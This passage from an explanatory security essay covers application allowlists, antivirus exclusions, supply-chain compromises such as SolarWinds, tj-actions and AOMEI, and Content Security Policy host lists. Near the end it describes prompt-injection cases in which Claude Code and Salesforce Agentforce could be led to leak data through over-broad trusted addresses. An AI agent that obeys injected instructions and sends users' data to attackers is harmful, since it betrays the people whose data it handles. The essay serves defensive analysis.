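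Harmless software used the same tools, but less often, in 2.05% of files. Suppose a company examines a million new programs, of which 1,000 are malicious. At the study's average rates, about 94 of the malicious programs would use these tools, but so would about 20,500 of the harmless ones. An alarm on every use would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The most common use in harmless software was running other code through a trusted program, which is also the use that most worries defenders of allowlists.

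The researchers then tested ten popular antivirus products against attacks that ran through six Windows utilities. The products detected 4 of the 60 combinations. The researchers told the manufacturers, waited nine months and repeated the test, and the products detected 25. But when they changed the malicious content and delivered it in the same way, 19 of those 25 attacks got through. In most of the new detections, the products had recognised the particular content and not the abuse of the utility. The products have had years to improve, so these results are a poor guide to how they would perform today.

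The most recent figures for remote-management tools come from Huntress. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers used these tools in 45% of the incidents Huntress recorded on endpoints (computers and similar devices) between January and March 2026. The figure excludes incidents that involved only online accounts. The earlier figures come from Channel Dive (2026) and, for 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023).

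| Period | Share of Huntress's incidents involving remote-management tools | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | 65% | Incidents in a report on small and medium-sized businesses |
| 2024 | 7% | All observed incidents |
| 2025 | About 25% | All observed incidents |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45% | Endpoint-related incidents |

The fall from 65% to 7% is hard to explain unless the company changed what it was counting. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is better evidence of a real increase. Huntress calls it a 277% jump, which almost exactly matches a rise from 6.5% to 24.5% of incidents, so the figure seems to describe the share of incidents, not their number. Part of the rise to 45% may come from leaving out incidents that involved only accounts.

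The figures also come only from Huntress's customers. Huntress protects over four million endpoints at more than 230,000 organisations, an average of about 17 each, so most must be small. Many probably rely on service providers who use remote-management tools every day. The figures may not apply to a bank or a government department, and they can't be used to estimate how often a legitimate installation leads to an attack. Huntress also sells a product that controls these tools. Even so, a method found in nearly half of its endpoint incidents is a routine problem for small businesses.

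### How defenders have replied

The most direct response is to remove the riskiest programs from the allowlist. Microsoft's recommended block rules, compiled with the help of outside security researchers, are a denylist of programs that can help attackers bypass application control. In the May 2022 version, as quoted in BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022), Microsoft advised organisations to block every listed program they didn't specifically need. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) had already urged administrators to test the rules and apply them to programs they weren't using.

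Administrators often need to add a denylist to an allowlist. A rule such as "allow anything Microsoft has signed" keeps Windows working with little effort, but it also admits compilers, debuggers and other tools that few office workers ever open. The denylist blocks such tools, but only those that somebody has already found and reported. CIS warns that operating system updates can bring new abusable tools that nobody has documented.

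Removing an unneeded tool is simpler than controlling it. If some people need a tool, MITRE recommends restricting it to their accounts. Administrators can also limit what a tool can reach. For example, CIS suggests using the firewall to block internet access for the utility that registers code libraries. The utility can still do its normal work on the computer, but attackers can't use it to load code directly from a website.

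PowerShell is harder to remove because so much administration depends on it. A better rule covers scripts as well as the interpreter, so that only approved scripts run. PowerShell can also record the code it executes, which investigators can read when an attacker has disguised a script. CIS warns that alerts for disguised commands will produce false alarms at first, and recommends measuring normal use before relying on the alerts.

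Defenders can also control which program may start another. A word processor rarely needs to start a script interpreter, so a rule can block that combination and leave the interpreter available to administrators. *ProblemChild* (2020) looks for attacks by picking out unusual pairs of this kind. The method is less useful when a trusted service starts the interpreter, because that pair looks ordinary. CIS reports that attackers have used Windows' own management service in this way. In the MSP360 case, the suspicious pair was the remote-management program starting PowerShell. Microsoft supplied a search for this pair, but administrators who use the product may create it for legitimate reasons, so at many companies an alert would work better than a block.

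Microsoft advised organisations to decide which remote-management tools they approve, require a second login factor for those, and block the rest by publisher. Lawrence (2026), who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, makes a similar recommendation in *Attack Techniques*, but points out that Windows itself includes a remote-help tool with no warning about scams. Blocking products one at a time would be less effective, because attackers can switch to another. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns* reports that some attackers appeared to move to SimpleHelp after the maker of ScreenConnect revoked signing certificates.

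A rule that approves a remote-management product also allows an attacker's own copy of it. The rule therefore has to specify which organisation's installation the software may connect to and which computers should have it. Huntress offers this in its own product, but any organisation can begin by listing the remote-management tools on its machines and naming a person responsible for each one.

### Is application control still worth using?

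Governments have kept recommending application control despite the known bypasses. Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures, has three maturity levels. According to Microsoft's guide, the first level already requires application control on workstations, covering scripts, code libraries and installers as well as ordinary programs. The second extends it to internet-facing servers and adds Microsoft's block rules, and the third extends it to the remaining servers. An organisation at the first level can therefore have application control without the block rules, which is reasonable only if it expects mostly simple attacks rather than attackers like Volt Typhoon.

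The NIST guide by Sedgewick and colleagues recommends application control most strongly for high-risk computers where security matters more than the freedom to run any program. Application control works well on a kiosk or control-room computer but badly on a developer's laptop, because the developer runs newly written code all day and needs many of the tools on Microsoft's denylist.

Johnson (2015), in *Finding Evil in the Whitelist*, considered the new bypass research and still called allowlists "extremely effective" at reducing malicious code, but he expected organisations to review their logs regularly because some attacks would get past the list. This seems the right way to use the research, since a list that blocks most unknown programs leaves fewer events to examine, which makes the misuse of trusted programs easier to find.

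Barr-Smith and colleagues' results support application control. Every malware sample they studied was a Windows program file, so a well-kept allowlist should have refused nearly all of them before they could call on a built-in utility, including the 9.41% that lived off the land. The exceptions would be files that an attacker could load through a program already on the list, which is the gap that Microsoft's block rules try to close. The 9.41% figure is therefore not evidence that a tenth of malware can get past an allowlist.

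Application control does much less against an intruder who has a stolen administrator account and types commands into approved tools. The intruder may never introduce an unknown file, so the defence depends on restricting those tools, limiting the account and noticing odd behaviour. The MSP360 attackers fell somewhere in between. They used genuine software throughout the early stages, but most of their victims probably didn't need it, and a tighter allowlist could have blocked it.

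The main argument against an allowlist is the work of maintaining it, which varies greatly between organisations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2022) published a worked example for a small business that uses only Microsoft 365 and web applications. The business uses Microsoft's reputation service to identify safe programs, so it doesn't have to write a rule for each one. That makes application control practical for an office with no security staff. However, a reputation service might well allow a genuine remote-management installer, so even this office would need a rule that blocks every remote-management tool except the one its IT provider uses.

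## What happens when the supplier of trusted software is compromised?

Even a strict, well-kept allowlist can admit an attack from a trusted supplier. In a supply-chain attack, intruders compromise a supplier to reach its customers through a channel they trust. The harmful file has the right signature or comes from the right server, so the allowlist lets it in.

### Bit9, a supplier of allowlists

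Bit9 sold application control software to the US government and at least 30 of the Fortune 100 companies, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2013), which broke the news of the attack in February 2013. A news story about the breach, reposted by a2zuseful (2013), puts the total at about 1,000 customers. Bit9's product trusted the company as a publisher by default, so protected computers would run anything signed with Bit9's key.

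In July 2012, intruders broke into one of Bit9's public web servers through a flaw that let them insert their own instructions into its database. KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013) reports that an employee had started a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) holding an older signing certificate, which Bit9 had not used since January. The intruders used the certificate to sign malware in July. The virtual machine was offline from August to December, and Bit9 learned of the breach only on 29 January 2013, when an outsider told the company.

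Softpedia's *Bit9 Says Its Systems Had Been Compromised Since July 2012* reports that Bit9 later counted 32 signed files, while KrebsOnSecurity puts the number at about 33. The files included backdoors, programs that give an attacker continuing access to a computer. The attackers targeted three Bit9 customers, apparently by planting malicious code on websites.

Bit9's chief executive blamed an "operational oversight", the company's failure to install its own product on some of its computers. But customers were exposed because a default rule accepted any file with Bit9's signature. Adding a product name and minimum version to the rule, the usual remedy for a loose publisher rule, would not have helped, because anyone with the signing key can write any product name and version into a file before signing it. Allowing only files whose hashes were on an approved list would have blocked the malware.

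Bit9 revoked the certificate, obtained a new one and began preparing an update to block malware signed with the old one, according to CRN's *Bit9 Admits Systems Breach, Stolen Code-Signing Certificates* (2013). Silicon UK reports that other security tools eventually caught the files that Bit9's product had let through, which is a good reason to inspect whitelisted programs too.

Harry Sverdlove, Bit9's chief technology officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers targeted Bit9 because they could not attack its customers directly. That is plausible for customers with strict allowlists, but Sverdlove offered no evidence that the attackers had tried to attack those customers first and failed.

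### Where attackers take over the trust

Software goes through several stages before it reaches a customer, and attackers have broken in at most of them. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, relied on stolen signing keys, as the Bit9 attack did, and its drivers had valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware makers, Realtek and JMicron. The worm spread widely but did physical damage only where it found the equipment that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges.

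Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, abused Windows updates without breaking into Microsoft's servers. An infected computer posed as an update server to others on its network and offered them a file that appeared to be signed by Microsoft. The attackers had forged a certificate by exploiting an outdated hash function. The forgery worked because Microsoft let certificates issued for checking software licences sign code too. This was over-whitelisting, because licence checks did not require code signing.

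NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, arrived through the official update channel of M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It then spread by itself through company networks, including those of multinational firms with offices in Ukraine.

Other intruders have attacked the build system, which turns source code into a finished program. They added malicious code to CCleaner, a clean-up tool for Windows, and to SolarWinds' network-management software before the companies signed the programs, so the signatures were genuine. At SolarWinds, the intruders swapped in their code during the build and then restored the original, so a reviewer of the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

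Kaseya makes remote-management software that IT service providers run on their own servers. In July 2021 the REvil ransomware group exploited flaws in those servers to take them over and send ransomware to the providers' customers, whose computers accepted instructions from the servers. The group did this without altering Kaseya's product at the source. Suppliers of such tools also often ask for exemptions from antivirus checks.

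An attacker using the name Jia Tan did useful work for about two years on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and became a co-maintainer of the project. In early 2024 the attacker released two versions with a backdoor that affected the program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

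| Case | Exposed | Pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Bit9 | About 1,000 customers | 3 customers |
| Stuxnet | About 100,000 infected computers | One Iranian enrichment plant |
| Flame | Windows computers on the same network as an infected one | About 1,000 computers, by an early estimate |
| NotPetya | About a million computers with M.E.Doc | No selection of victims |
| CCleaner | 2.27 million users | 40 computers |
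| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | 9 US agencies and about 100 companies |
| Kaseya | 800,000 to a million businesses managed by its customers | Up to 1,500 businesses, through fewer than 60 direct customers |
| XZ Utils | Users of test versions of several Linux systems | None known |

Most of these figures come from the suppliers or the security companies that investigated, and they don't all measure the same thing. For example, the SolarWinds figure covers customers who may have installed the altered version, while the Stuxnet figure covers actual infections.

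The spies pursued only a small part of what they could reach. In the CCleaner attack, they went after about one computer for every 57,000 users. Being selective helps spies stay hidden, since every extra victim is another chance for somebody to notice. REvil and the NotPetya attackers had less reason to be selective, because victims notice ransomware and destruction anyway.

Every organisation with the altered SolarWinds software, including those the attackers ignored, had to find out whether anyone had used it to get in.

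### Why did a version label carry the tj-actions attack?

Many suppliers now build and test their software automatically. GitHub Actions, a service from the widely used code-sharing site GitHub, runs build and test jobs whenever somebody changes a project. Developers assemble these jobs from ready-made components that other people maintain. The jobs often hold the passwords and access keys needed to publish the finished software, and a malicious component may be able to read them.

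A job can refer to a component by tag or by commit. A tag is a label, such as "v45", that the component's maintainers can move from one version of the code to another. A commit is a saved state of the code that GitHub identifies by a hash.

In March 2025 an attacker gained control of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists changed files. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, reports that over 23,000 repositories (stored projects) used it. The attacker added malicious code and moved the existing tags (version labels) to it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025) lists v1 to v45.0.7 as affected, so even a job set to use the tag for a version reviewed years earlier received the new code. That code copied secrets into the job's log, which strangers can often read if the project is public.

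Jobs that named an earlier commit were safe. The hash depends on the content, so the attacker could not put different code behind it.

Gil and colleagues traced the attack back to SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors. In November 2024 one of its maintainers put a personal access token, which works like a password for automated use, into a job to work around a technical problem. That job also handled code submitted by strangers, and the attacker stole the token in December. In March the attacker used it to get a second token, whose owner worked on both SpotBugs and another project, reviewdog. The second token apparently gave access to both projects, so the attacker could now reach reviewdog too. One of tj-actions' jobs relied on reviewdog's code, which let the attacker steal a tj-actions token.

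The attacker also exploited trust in automation by adding the malicious change to a genuine request from Renovate, an automated account that keeps components up to date. The change appeared to come from Renovate, and the project was set to accept the request without review.

The first target seems to have been a project at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Less than two hours before the wider attack, the attacker obtained permission to change the project by using a job that had far more authority than it needed to list changed files. Coinbase removed the job after a security report and told Gil and colleagues that the attack had done no damage.

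The wider damage was smaller than the figure of 23,000 suggests. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* cites the security company Endor Labs, which counted 5,416 repositories that referred to the component, of which 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were tokens that expired when the job ended, according to SecurityWeek. Others could have been much more useful to an attacker. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys and private keys among the secrets at risk and tells affected organisations to replace any that leaked.

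### Tampering that lasts for minutes

The tj-actions attack lasted about a day, but in 2026 attackers tampered with AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, for only a few minutes at a time. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes repeated changes to files on AOMEI's servers between April and July, each lasting five to ten minutes before the genuine files were restored. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed incidents: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July.

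The attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in the program's code, because they could use Backupper's own features to download and run a package. Backupper regularly downloads a settings file that gives a package's address and a checksum, a short value that confirms the download is the expected one. *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026) explains that the program never authenticated this file. Anyone who could change the address could therefore change the checksum to match, and the check would succeed. A second unauthenticated file, which controlled promotional pop-ups, then caused the package to run, although showing advertisements doesn't require the ability to start programs.

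The short windows limited the number of victims but also made the attack hard to find. A copy of the program that checks for updates once a day at a random time has about a 1.5% chance of hitting one of the three confirmed windows. An investigator who downloads the files once a day has the same chance of seeing the malicious version.

ManageEngine, the software company where Santharam and colleagues work, caught the attack because its endpoint detection software was monitoring the backup program, Backupper. On 28 May the software recorded Backupper installing a remote-administration tool at two unrelated customers. By the time one of them raised the matter on 7 June, the malicious installer had deleted itself, so the investigators had only the recorded activity to work from. If the customers had exempted Backupper from inspection, there might have been no record.

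Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. According to ManageEngine, AOMEI first blamed the problem on someone intercepting the updates on their way to customers. The attackers attacked at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of them on its server only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of an attack in July.

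Google identified affected organisations in 11 countries but gave no total. It considered the attack opportunistic because any copy of the software that checked during the attack received the malicious files. AOMEI says it has secured its servers, but Mitchell (2026) points out in *Google uncovers brief AOMEI supply chain malware attack* that this does not help computers that are already infected.

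Application control might have helped. The malicious installer was unsigned, so an allowlist based on signatures or hashes should have blocked it. Customers who had named Backupper as a trusted updater could have lost that protection, because their application control software would have added the new file to the allowlist automatically. In the July 20 window, the attackers also used an invisible pop-up to make computers send them password hashes, a method that could work even where the malware could not run.

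In November 2026, ASEC's *Software Supply Chain Attack via the Official SoftwareOK Website* (2026) disclosed that attackers had tampered with the installers for Q-Dir and DesktopOK, two free Windows tools. ASEC is the research centre of the South Korean security company AhnLab. According to IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (2026), the altered installer ran a genuine, signed copy of the program so that everything looked normal while it installed remote-control malware in the background. Existing copies also downloaded malicious files when they updated themselves. ASEC has not established how the attackers replaced the installers.

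The hashes of the altered files didn't match the ones on SoftwareOK's download page, so anyone who compared them could have seen that something was wrong. That was partly luck, because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the published hash too.

*Unpacking the SoftwareOK attack chain* (Jomadkar, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation, and ThreatRoundup's *The Q-Dir Supply Chain Hack Left a Second Backdoor Behind* (2026) summarises the findings. The altered installer also arrived through package managers, which install and update other software, and some computers received a second backdoor that reinstalling the tool did not remove. The malicious file appeared under several names, so ThreatRoundup advises searching for it by hash.

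### Which repairs would have stopped these attacks?

Hash pinning means accepting only a file or commit whose hash has already been approved. It would have kept the signed malware off Bit9's customers' computers, and it did protect jobs that pinned tj-actions to a commit hash. It works because the customer keeps the hash where the supplier can't change it. AOMEI's checksum failed because it came from the same place as the file it was supposed to verify. A pin also has no effect unless software checks it, which doesn't happen for some AI agent plugins.

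Pinning keeps a project on the version somebody approved, even if approving it was a mistake. After the tj-actions attack, anyone who had pinned the malicious commit needed to change it at once, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*. People who used tags didn't need to make this change, because the maintainers had already moved the tags back to safe code.

A pinned component may also fetch other components by tag. Gil and colleagues counted about 3,000 public repositories that depended directly on the reviewdog component, and roughly 160,000 three levels further down the chain. If a project pins only the first component, the tags for the others can still be moved to different code. Every update also needs a new pin, so people use automated accounts like Renovate to make the change. If nobody reviews those changes, the project is again trusting whatever version is latest.

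Pinning can't help if the official release was already malicious when the customer approved it, as with CCleaner and SolarWinds. Reproducible builds are designed for this problem. In a reproducible build, the same source code always produces exactly the same file, so independent parties can build the software themselves and compare the results. A difference suggests that someone has interfered with one of the build systems. An outsider could have found SolarWinds' altered file this way, but only with access to the source code, which most commercial suppliers keep private.

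Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the packaged source code that Linux distributors downloaded but not in the project's public repository. Two people who built from the same package would have got the same compromised program, so comparing their builds would not have revealed the backdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have shown the difference, although a co-maintainer could have hidden the code in the repository as well.

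A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a file. A customer who required one would have refused the Bit9 malware, because the attackers made it outside the company's normal build process. The requirement should also catch a replaced installer like SoftwareOK's, unless the intruders had also reached the build system. At SolarWinds the record might have looked normal, since the official build system did produce the malicious file. At tj-actions it would have correctly listed the project's repository as the source of the code.

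None of these measures would have helped much against the Kaseya attackers, who sent instructions through a genuine management server. The remedy for such an attack is to limit what the server can make computers do and who can connect to it.

### Is it safer to wait before updating?

A customer can also wait before installing a new version, in the hope that somebody else finds any malicious code first. The wait helps only if it lasts longer than discovery takes. One week would have been too short for the malicious versions of CCleaner and XZ Utils, which each went undetected for about a month, and for those of SolarWinds' software, which went undetected for around nine months.

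A wait based on version numbers would have failed against the tj-actions attack, even though the attack was over in about a day. The attacker moved old version labels to new code, so a version that seemed years old could contain code written that week. The waiting period has to apply to the code itself, which in practice means combining it with a pin.

Customers who waited a week before downloading AOMEI's package would almost certainly have received a clean copy, but those who downloaded it immediately and waited a week to install it could still have installed the malware.

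Waiting to install an update also relies on other people installing it sooner and noticing any problems. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because he was running a test version of Linux that already included it. Security companies can examine new releases without installing them on real computers, but for months they did not catch SolarWinds' altered software that way.

The main objection to delaying updates is that it also delays security fixes. NotPetya involved both risks. It arrived through an update, then spread partly by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Companies that had delayed that fix were easier to infect, although NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords.

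A rough calculation can compare the risk of installing a malicious update with the risk of delaying a security fix. Suppose a company installs 1,000 updates a year, one update in 10,000 is malicious, and other people discover 80% of the malicious ones within a week. Waiting a week before installing updates then prevents 0.08 compromises a year. But if 50 of the updates fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the wait leaves each flaw open for seven more days, a total of 350 extra days of exposure. If both kinds of compromise do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack through each open flaw is below about one in 4,400 per day.

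These numbers are invented, and the answer will differ between programs. A flaw may be far more dangerous than in this example if it is in an internet-facing server, and much less dangerous if it is in a tool that only developers use. So using a single waiting period for all software is probably a mistake.

If a company installs security fixes immediately but delays other updates, it is safer to have someone outside the supplier determine which updates skip the wait. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the supplier's release process can label malware a security fix. The company could, for example, use CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and let an update skip the wait only when it fixes one of those flaws.

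## What happens when trusted software and web addresses are exempt from checks?

The AOMEI attack was discovered because security software was still monitoring a backup program that customers had approved. An allowlist entry lets a program run, while an antivirus exclusion stops antivirus software from inspecting a program, file or folder. Administrators can grant either one without the other, but they can easily assume that approved software needs no inspection.

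The wording of some products encourages this assumption. In the antivirus product that Kaseya documents for its customers, administrators can add programs to a list of "trusted" applications. The product then stops monitoring those programs' file activity, network activity, suspicious behaviour and attempts to access the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. An administrator who only meant to permit a program would turn off most of the checks on what it does. Administrators can also exclude whole folders, or every file with a particular word in its name.

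Suppose attackers place 1,000 malicious files on a company's computers. The allowlist blocks 95% of them and antivirus software catches 70% of the rest, so 15 files run. If the files are in a folder that the antivirus software skips, 50 run. If a path rule in the allowlist also permits every program in that folder, all 1,000 run. Administrators can easily make both mistakes with the same folder, because a product's installation folder is the obvious one to add to both the antivirus exclusions and the allowlist.

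### Why do suppliers ask for antivirus exclusions?

Some files are excluded from antivirus scanning because scanning can break the programs that use them. The clearest case is Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, which keeps its database and log files open while it works. Microsoft's *Running Windows antivirus software on Exchange servers* warns that Exchange can fail severely if antivirus software locks or quarantines one of these files. On domain controllers, according to Microsoft's *Virus scanning recommendations for Enterprise computers that are running Windows*, scanners may wrongly mark files as changed, which makes the servers copy them to one another unnecessarily.

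SolarWinds gave vaguer reasons. When the intrusion into its updates became public in December 2020, its support site was advising customers to consider excluding its product folders from antivirus scans. The advice, quoted in TechTarget's *SolarWinds struggles with response to supply chain attack*, mentioned possible application problems, unexpected behaviour and poor performance. A disclaimer called it a suggestion that might have come from third parties and that customers should review for themselves. Costin Raiu, a research director at Kaspersky, responded, "This is nuts." According to Krebs on Security (2020), the advice also covered restrictions that organisations impose centrally on Windows computers, and may have helped the malicious update go undetected.

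That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the exclusions mattered without knowing how many customers had followed the advice. The malicious file was new and had a genuine SolarWinds signature, so many scanners would probably have missed it at first even without the exclusions. The exclusions may have done more harm after the attack became public. Antivirus companies could then update their products to detect the file, but a product that skipped the SolarWinds folders would not have found it.

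By April 2021 SolarWinds had replaced the article with a notice that it was under internal review. A post on the company's user forum, *Any updates files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning*, reproduced the notice. The current version of the article, *Files and directories to exclude from antivirus scanning for Orion Platform products* (2018), dates from January 2025. In it, SolarWinds says that the vast majority of installations run alongside antivirus software without harm, that exclusions are not necessary, and that customers should assess files before excluding them. It also offers to work with antivirus companies to correct false alarms, which fixes the problem for every customer without leaving files unscanned.

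SolarWinds still suggests turning off active scanning during installation if antivirus software blocks files in the installation folder. This is risky because a tampered installer would do its damage then. TechTarget reported that the altered file was still available in downloads from SolarWinds' website the day after the attack became public in December 2020.

### How did exclusions help the Kaseya attackers?

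Kaseya's remote-management product runs a program called an agent (unrelated to AI agents) on each managed computer. Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps*, still online in 2026, tells customers that antivirus software must exclude eight folders and trust a long list of programs for the agent to work properly. One of these programs is curl, a general-purpose tool for transferring files.

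The most dangerous entry is the agent's working folder, because the agent saves new files there and runs them. In July 2021, the REvil group took over Kaseya servers and used this folder to deliver its ransomware. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) explains that Kaseya required the exclusion, so the program that installed the ransomware reached customers' computers unchecked. The attackers had also disguised the file to get past scanners, which was probably unnecessary in an excluded folder.

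Some defences still worked despite the exclusions. Several antivirus products detected the ransomware itself, and Sophos says its own product watches for file encryption anywhere on a protected drive, including in folders an administrator has excluded. Sophos has an interest in promoting that feature, but the design is sensible. If a supplier insists on an exclusion for file scanning, the customer can still keep the checks on what programs do.

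### Why did Microsoft withdraw some of its exclusions?

For years Microsoft told Exchange customers to exclude certain folders and programs from antivirus scans. Microsoft's *Update on the Exchange Server Antivirus Exclusions* (2023) withdrew four of these exclusions. They covered two folders that belong to the web server behind Exchange, as well as PowerShell and the program that runs web applications. Microsoft had concluded that the exclusions were no longer needed and could hide two common kinds of attack: web shells, which are scripts that an intruder plants on a web server to control it remotely, and malicious modules added to the web server software.

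Microsoft had found that removing the exclusions did not harm performance or stability, but it had tested this only with its own antivirus product, Microsoft Defender, on fully updated copies of Exchange Server 2019. It believed the change was also safe for the 2013 and 2016 versions, and told customers to restore the exclusions and report the problem if anything went wrong. Customers with another company's antivirus software had less evidence that the change was safe, but they could still reasonably try it and reverse it if necessary.

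All four exclusions covered places where code runs. Most of the folders still on Microsoft's list hold data, such as mailboxes, message queues and logs. The case for excluding them is stronger, because a scanner can damage an open database and Exchange does not run the database's contents as a program. However, the list still includes more than 40 programs. It also includes common file types such as .txt and .config, in case somebody moves Exchange's files to an unexpected folder. In its general advice for Windows, Microsoft warns against excluding system files by type, because it cannot control which other files use the same extensions.

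That general advice is also stricter because Microsoft calls exclusions a last resort and says a system is safer without any. It advises administrators to first update the antivirus software, check whether its settings are too aggressive, and ask its maker for help. If they still need an exclusion, naming specific files may give more protection than excluding a whole folder.

Suppliers still publish exclusion lists. Veeam (2015), a backup company, updated its list in August 2026. Citrix's *Endpoint Security, Antivirus, and Antimalware Best Practices* warns that exclusions give attackers more ways in, but describes its list as the best trade-off in most cases and recommends rigorous testing first. CISA advises buyers to be wary of products that require them to disable antivirus tools. If a data folder must be excluded, application control can reduce the risk by blocking all programs from running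 there. This doesn't work for Kaseya's working folder, because the product needs to run files from it.

### What can go wrong with a trusted web address?

A rule that trusts a web address usually trusts everything at that address, including material its owner did not write. The best measurements of this problem come from Content Security Policy, which lets a website tell browsers which sources may supply the scripts on its pages. It is a second line of defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into somebody else's web page and the script runs with that website's authority in each visitor's browser. Under a traditional policy, the browser refuses scripts from any source the website has not listed.

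In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched about 106 billion pages in Google's index. They found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts (named sites such as www.example.com), but many were copies, including one that an e-commerce service used on more than 600,000 hosts. They removed the duplicates and automatically checked whether an attacker could bypass each of the 26,011 remaining policies.

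| Group of policies | Number | Attacker could get round the policy | Policy listed at least one unsafe host |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% | 75.81% |
| Enforced policies meant to limit scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% | 79.17% |
| Enforced policies without obvious mistakes | 2,437 | 51.05% | 41.65% |

The headline figure of 94.72% overstates the problem with trusted addresses, because 87.63% of the policies meant to limit scripts allowed scripts written directly into the page. That removes the protection regardless of which hosts are on the list. The bottom row is a better guide because it covers only websites that had avoided the obvious mistakes. Even among these, about four in ten trusted a host that an attacker could use.

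Some of those hosts offered data in the form of a script and let the requester choose part of the script's text. Others stored copies of AngularJS, a popular programming library that treats parts of a page as instructions. Both features are harmless in ordinary use, so the hosts' owners had no reason to remove them. The features became dangerous when another website listed the host as a safe source of scripts. This is another confused deputy, because the attacker's instructions arrive through a host that has permission to supply code.

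Longer lists were much less safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. If each host had a one in five chance of being unsafe, a list of 12 would include at least one unsafe host 93% of the time. The proportion was higher than one in five among popular hosts. Of the 15 that appeared most often, 12 were unsafe and two more were unsafe in combination with another common setting. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, where the researchers worked.

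Removing the dangerous features from the popular hosts would have made little difference. An attacker could defeat 68% of all the policies using only the ten most useful hosts, and could still have defeated 66% through other hosts if those ten had been fixed. Listing a specific path on a host was also unreliable, because browsers relax the path restriction when a listed host redirects a request.

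These rates are a decade old, and the web has changed since. They were probably underestimates at the time, because the researchers checked for only some of the ways a listed host can be unsafe.

### Trusting the script instead of its address

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed replacing lists of hosts with nonces. A nonce is a random value that the website generates each time it sends a page. The website puts the nonce in its policy and attaches it to every script it means to include, and the browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce. An attacker who inserts a script into the page can't predict the nonce, so the browser refuses to run the inserted script.

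Many scripts load further scripts, which would not have the nonce. The researchers therefore proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets a trusted script pass its permission to the scripts it loads. They tested the approach on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. Its developers had introduced a policy with a list of allowed addresses in February 2015 and made five major changes to it that year. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included at least one unsafe source. The application already attached nonces to its scripts, so the developers could drop the list without rewriting anything. They had not needed to change the policy again by the time of the study.

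Nonces have weaknesses too. An attacker who can insert text inside a trusted script can still run code. If a trusted script builds another script's address from text that an attacker controls, the browser will load whatever is at that address, whereas a host list would limit which hosts it could load from. Nonces also don't protect against a compromised supplier, because the website attaches the nonce to the supplier's script as usual. A website can enforce a nonce policy and a host list together, so that each script must satisfy both. This gives a security team some control over which suppliers developers use, but the list needs maintenance.

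The same problem affects AI agents. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker using prompt injection could therefore make Claude Code leak data through requests to the attacker's own pages on the site, without the user seeing a permission prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) classes it as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs".

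Lists of allowed network addresses can be too broad in the same way. CISA reports that organisations often allow all the addresses belonging to a hosting or cloud company, even though attackers can rent space there too. It recommends allowing only the addresses that a service needs and reviewing the list regularly.

### When a trusted address changes hands

An address can also become unsafe because somebody else acquires it. Anyone may buy a web domain after its registration lapses, and an allowlist that names the domain will then trust the buyer. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy*, used the Internet Archive to follow the security policies of 10,000 highly ranked websites over time. They found that attackers could get round even policies that looked secure by registering a listed domain that had expired or was a misspelling.

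According to SecurityWeek, researchers at the security company Noma found in 2025 that Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, still trusted an expired domain. An attacker could have bought the domain and used it to receive customer records stolen through prompt injection. Salesforce regained the domain and, six weeks after Noma's report, began to enforce an allowlist of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

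This repair lasts only if the organisation keeps its allowlist of addresses current. It can record who owns each listed domain, renew its own domains automatically and delete entries it no longer uses. It has less control over other companies' domains, which is a reason to keep the list short.

### Watching what trusted tools normally do

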